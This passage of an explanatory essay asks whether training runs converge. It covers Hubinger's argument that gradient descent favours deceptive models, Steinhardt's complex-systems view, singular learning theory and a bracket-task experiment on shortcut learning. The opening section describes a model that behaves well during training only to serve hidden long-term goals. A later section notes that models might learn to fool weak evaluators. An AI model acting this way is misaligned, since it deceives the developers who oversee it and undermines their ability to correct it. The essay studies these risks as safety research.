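2. Training improves these goals and the model's knowledge of the world at the same time, so the model understands how it is being trained before its goals are accurate.
3. Training can then improve performance by making the model act on what it knows about the developers' wishes.
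4. Giving the model the right goal, or an accurate way of finding out what it is, takes many small corrections. Making its existing goals long-term takes one simple change, after which good behaviour in training serves those goals.
5. Gradient descent favours the shorter and steeper route, so the model becomes deceptive.

If all runs converge, the order of these steps doesn't matter, and Hubinger compares the complexity of the finished models instead. All of them need the same knowledge and ability to plan, so they differ mainly in their goals. The deceptive model is simpler because almost any simple long-term goal is enough for it, whereas an aligned model has to encode a complicated human goal or a reliable way of identifying it. The deceptive model does need extra reasoning to work out how to behave, which would count against it if developers favoured fast algorithms. Hubinger doubts they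 will do so strongly enough for this to matter, because he expects models chosen for speed to generalise worse.

The two arguments have different premises, so evidence against one does not refute the other. The weakest premise of the first is that a model needs only one simple change to acquire long-term goals, and Hubinger does not measure how large that change would be. The second assumes that training favours short descriptions of goals in particular, which does not follow from a general preference for simple functions. Hubinger calls his account a simplified story and expects real models to be messier.

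He thinks it slightly more likely that runs converge, partly because Mingard and colleagues found that SGD behaves much like a Bayesian sampler. But that finding is compatible with large differences between runs, because a sampler can give different results each time. If the nesting rule had 31% of the posterior probability, a perfect sampler would produce it in 31% of runs and something else in the rest.

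The right precautions also depend on whether early structure survives training. If it does, developers can inspect a model while its goals are still rough and correct them before it has any reason to hide them. If late training reorganises the model, an early inspection that found no problems may no longer apply by the end.

### Does complexity make networks hard to control?

In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that deep networks are complex adaptive systems, like traffic, ecosystems and financial markets. Such systems have feedback loops and behaviour that nobody can trace to a single part, so attempts to control them often backfire. For example, a new road can attract so many drivers that congestion gets worse. Steinhardt concludes that the usual engineering methods of reliable parts, separate modules and spare capacity will not be enough to make deep networks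 safe.

A system's complexity does not by itself show that it is hard to control. The linear regression with a million weights also has many components that adapt together, yet its training is easy to predict and control. Unlike the regression, most of Steinhardt's examples include people, animals or pathogens that respond to an intervention in ways that defeat it.

Steinhardt concedes that single neurons are not adaptive agents, but gives two reasons why networks might still resist control. Groups of neurons could begin to act like agents and resist change, as compulsions in a human brain can resist treatment. Deployed models also interact with users, some of whom try to bypass safeguards. The second reason is better supported, but it concerns the difficulty of controlling how a model is used, rather than how it is trained. He wrote that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet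 common in deep networks, though he expected them to appear.

He recommends careful oversight from the beginning of training, because a model that first learns to fool weak evaluators might get better at deception as the evaluators improve. This advice relies on path dependence, since early oversight has a lasting effect only if what the model learns early persists. One commenter replied that oversight cannot remain good once a model is far more capable than its overseers, so early oversight could only delay the problem. Another called modern civilisation the grandest example of a system that produces results people don't want, and urged developers to ask whether their products make civilisation better or worse. Both commenters accept the comparison between networks and complex systems, which is the claim that most needs evidence.

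### Weather and climate

If tiny differences grow exponentially during training, nobody can predict the final weights, but the model's behavior may still be predictable. Weather is chaotic, so nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day months ahead, yet everyone can predict that July will be warmer than January. Similarly, in the double well at η = 2, the weight's position after fifty steps is practically unpredictable, but the long-run average loss is 1/8 from almost every starting point.

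The climate analogy holds only if the property of interest is a stable average. A trained model is the state of one run at the step where training stopped, like the weather on one day. Its behaviour is predictable despite chaos only if the model would have behaved nearly the same way in any other state where the run could have ended. An average over many test questions may meet this condition, because accidental differences in the answers can cancel out.

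As the repeated runs showed, these differences cancel out if errors are independent, but not if many questions depend on one skill. If each run has a 1/2 chance of answering each question correctly, even a correlation of 0.1 across runs between the answers to any two questions keeps the standard deviation of a run's score above about 16 percentage points, however many questions the test has. In the bracket test, one rule determines nearly all of a run's answers, so the run's average score is almost as hard to predict as a single answer.

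Climate science also predicts frequencies, such as the share of rainy days in April. Repeated training can show how often a recipe produces the shortcut. That frequency helps someone who will train many models, but it is less useful to a developer who trains one model and gives it to millions of people, because that one model may or may not have the shortcut. Averages can also depend on the starting point. At η = 1.5 in the double well, chaotic runs in the two wells have different long-run averages, so knowing that the motion is chaotic is not enough to predict either the path or the average.

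### How degeneracy enters the free energy

Singular learning theory is an attempt to predict the broad course of learning without tracking individual weights. Sumio Watanabe developed it for Bayesian learning, in which the posterior over the weights changes as the number of examples grows. Researchers including Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland have applied it to neural networks.

The theory compares solutions by their loss and by their degeneracy, which is how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches 0, where λ is the local learning coefficient. If there are d weights and the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is d/2. If there are two weights but the loss is just x², λ is 1/2 instead of 1, because the second weight doesn't affect the loss. If the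 loss is x⁴, λ is 1/4. A lower λ means a more degenerate solution, which the theory counts as simpler.

Degeneracy matters because the posterior adds up the probability of all the weights around a solution. With n examples and a roughly even prior, the probability of a setting is proportional to e^(−nL), where L is its loss. This falls by a factor of e whenever the loss rises by 1/n, so most of the probability lies within about 1/n of the minimum loss. The volume of that region is proportional to n^(−λ). The total probability is therefore roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is the free energy

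F ≈ nL + λ ln n

The solution with the lowest free energy dominates the posterior. The loss term grows faster with the number of examples than the λ term, so a simple solution can dominate at first and a more accurate one later. Suppose the accurate solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 10. The simple solution is favoured up to about 9,100 examples. Around that point, the odds go from 100 to 1 in its favour to 100 to 1 against it within about 1,000 examples. This is why the theory predicts distinct stages of learning whose order depends on the losses and degeneracies of the solutions rather than on the details of a run.

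*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that the simple solution could be an unwanted shortcut. It could then be preferred for a time even though it fits the training data less well. If the two solutions fit equally well, as in the bracket task, more data of the same kind only strengthen the preference for the one with the lower λ.

Developmental interpretability is the search for such stages in real networks. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes its method as modelling training as idealised Bayesian learning, predicting the stages, and testing the predictions on networks trained with ordinary optimisers. Several results fit the theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which transformers learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. SGD first approached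 a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to a memorised one with a higher λ. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), as an agent learned to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese, its errors fell in steps while λ rose in steps. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) found that λ tracked the onset of generalisation in grokking.

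### SGD is not Bayesian sampling

The main objection is that the free energy describes a posterior, whereas SGD follows a single path. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD does not necessarily find the weights that the posterior favours. The number of training steps is also a different quantity from the number of examples n. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that SGD usually minimises the loss on a fixed sample, and that non-analytic activation functions such as ReLU would require a separate theory.

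Excluding failed runs can hide a difference between a Bayesian theory and actual training. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) found that its Bayesian theory agreed with networks trained by the optimiser Adam, but it excluded runs that got stuck at poor minima. A posterior at any temperature above zero cannot get stuck, because it describes what happens after unlimited time. The agreement therefore supports the theory's account of successful runs but gives no estimate of how often runs fail.

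One response is to limit claims to the solution a run has reached. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each point on a training path as a separate Bayesian model. Researchers can then measure the degeneracy of that solution without assuming that runs reach solutions with the probabilities a posterior would assign them. But they can't use this measurement to predict which of two distant solutions the next run will reach.

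### Changing which bracket rule wins

In the discussion of *My impression of singular learning theory*, the post's author said that the theory's extra mathematics had not led them to any new predictions about networks. Wang and Murfet tested a new prediction from the theory on the bracket task. If training favours the rule with the lower λ, adding examples that raise one rule's λ should make more runs learn the other rule.

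Wang and Murfet estimated λ by adding noise to a trained network, holding it near its original weights, and measuring how much its loss rose on average. A small rise indicates a degenerate solution. They then calculated how much each training example would change λ if it appeared more often. Two types of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have two extra brackets of either kind and tend to close brackets before opening them. All these sequences are invalid under both rules, so neither type is direct evidence of which rule is right. They added each type to the original data and trained 100 new models on each version.

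| Training data | Effect on λ | Average score on the left-out sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Rose for nesting, barely changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | Fell for both, but more for nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes shifted the runs in the predicted direction, and the first made all 100 runs learn the shortcut. The second was meant to raise the λ of the counting rule, but it lowered the λ of both the counting rule and the shortcut. Wang and Murfet suggest that their calculation, which is exact only for tiny changes in the data, may not cover changes this large.

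The experiment is good evidence that λ can guide changes to the data, but weaker evidence that SGD samples from the posterior, which Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis. The added sequences may make one rule slower to learn, in which case an explanation based on the training path would predict the same shift. The original results also fit the simple formula only if the two rules have nearly equal λ. With 100,000 examples, a difference of 1 in λ gives odds of 100,000 to 1. A split of 69 to 31 would need a difference of only about 0.07, small enough for the terms the formula omits to matter.

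Another test used a language model with 3 million parameters. When text that repeats earlier phrases had no weight in training, the attention heads that continue such repetitions hardly formed. When that text had four times its usual weight, the heads formed sooner. This is a less demanding test of the theory, since most accounts of learning predict that a network won't learn a skill its training doesn't reward.

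### Re-running, certifying and watching for early signs

The positions have different consequences for a developer who has two models with equal loss and suspects that one has learned a shortcut.

| Position | Re-running the recipe | Testing one model to certify another | Watching for early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents decide | May give the other rule | Unreliable | Useful, if early circuits survive |
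| Runs converge | Gives the same rule | Reliable for the same recipe | Late changes can overturn the result |
| Steinhardt's control argument | No definite prediction | Doubtful, because users and other systems also affect behaviour | Important, because bad habits may be hard to remove later |
| Singular learning theory | Favours the rule with the lower λ if losses are equal | Equal loss is not enough, and a different λ is a warning | A change in λ may mark a new stage |

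In the bracket task, certifying one model by testing another would often fail. If each run had followed one rule exactly, a developer who tested a model that checks nesting and then released a different run would have released a model that uses the shortcut 69% of the time. Testing more runs helps only slowly. Even if all ten tested runs pass, the training recipe's true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

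Testing the model that will be released is safer, but only if the tests include the right inputs. Here a few sequences like `)(` are enough to expose the shortcut. For a large language model, nobody has a list of all the shortcuts that fit its training data, and an ordinary test set may leave out the same cases as the training set. Measuring λ might show that two models with equal scores work differently, but not which one has the shortcut, and models that follow different rules could have the same λ.

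The bracket task could also show how well early tests predict the final rule. An experimenter could save checkpoints from all 100 runs and test each checkpoint on the left-out sequences. If runs joined one of the two groups early and stayed there, a test partway through training would reliably predict the final rule. If many runs switched groups late, developers would have to repeat the test at the end, however clear the early result had been.
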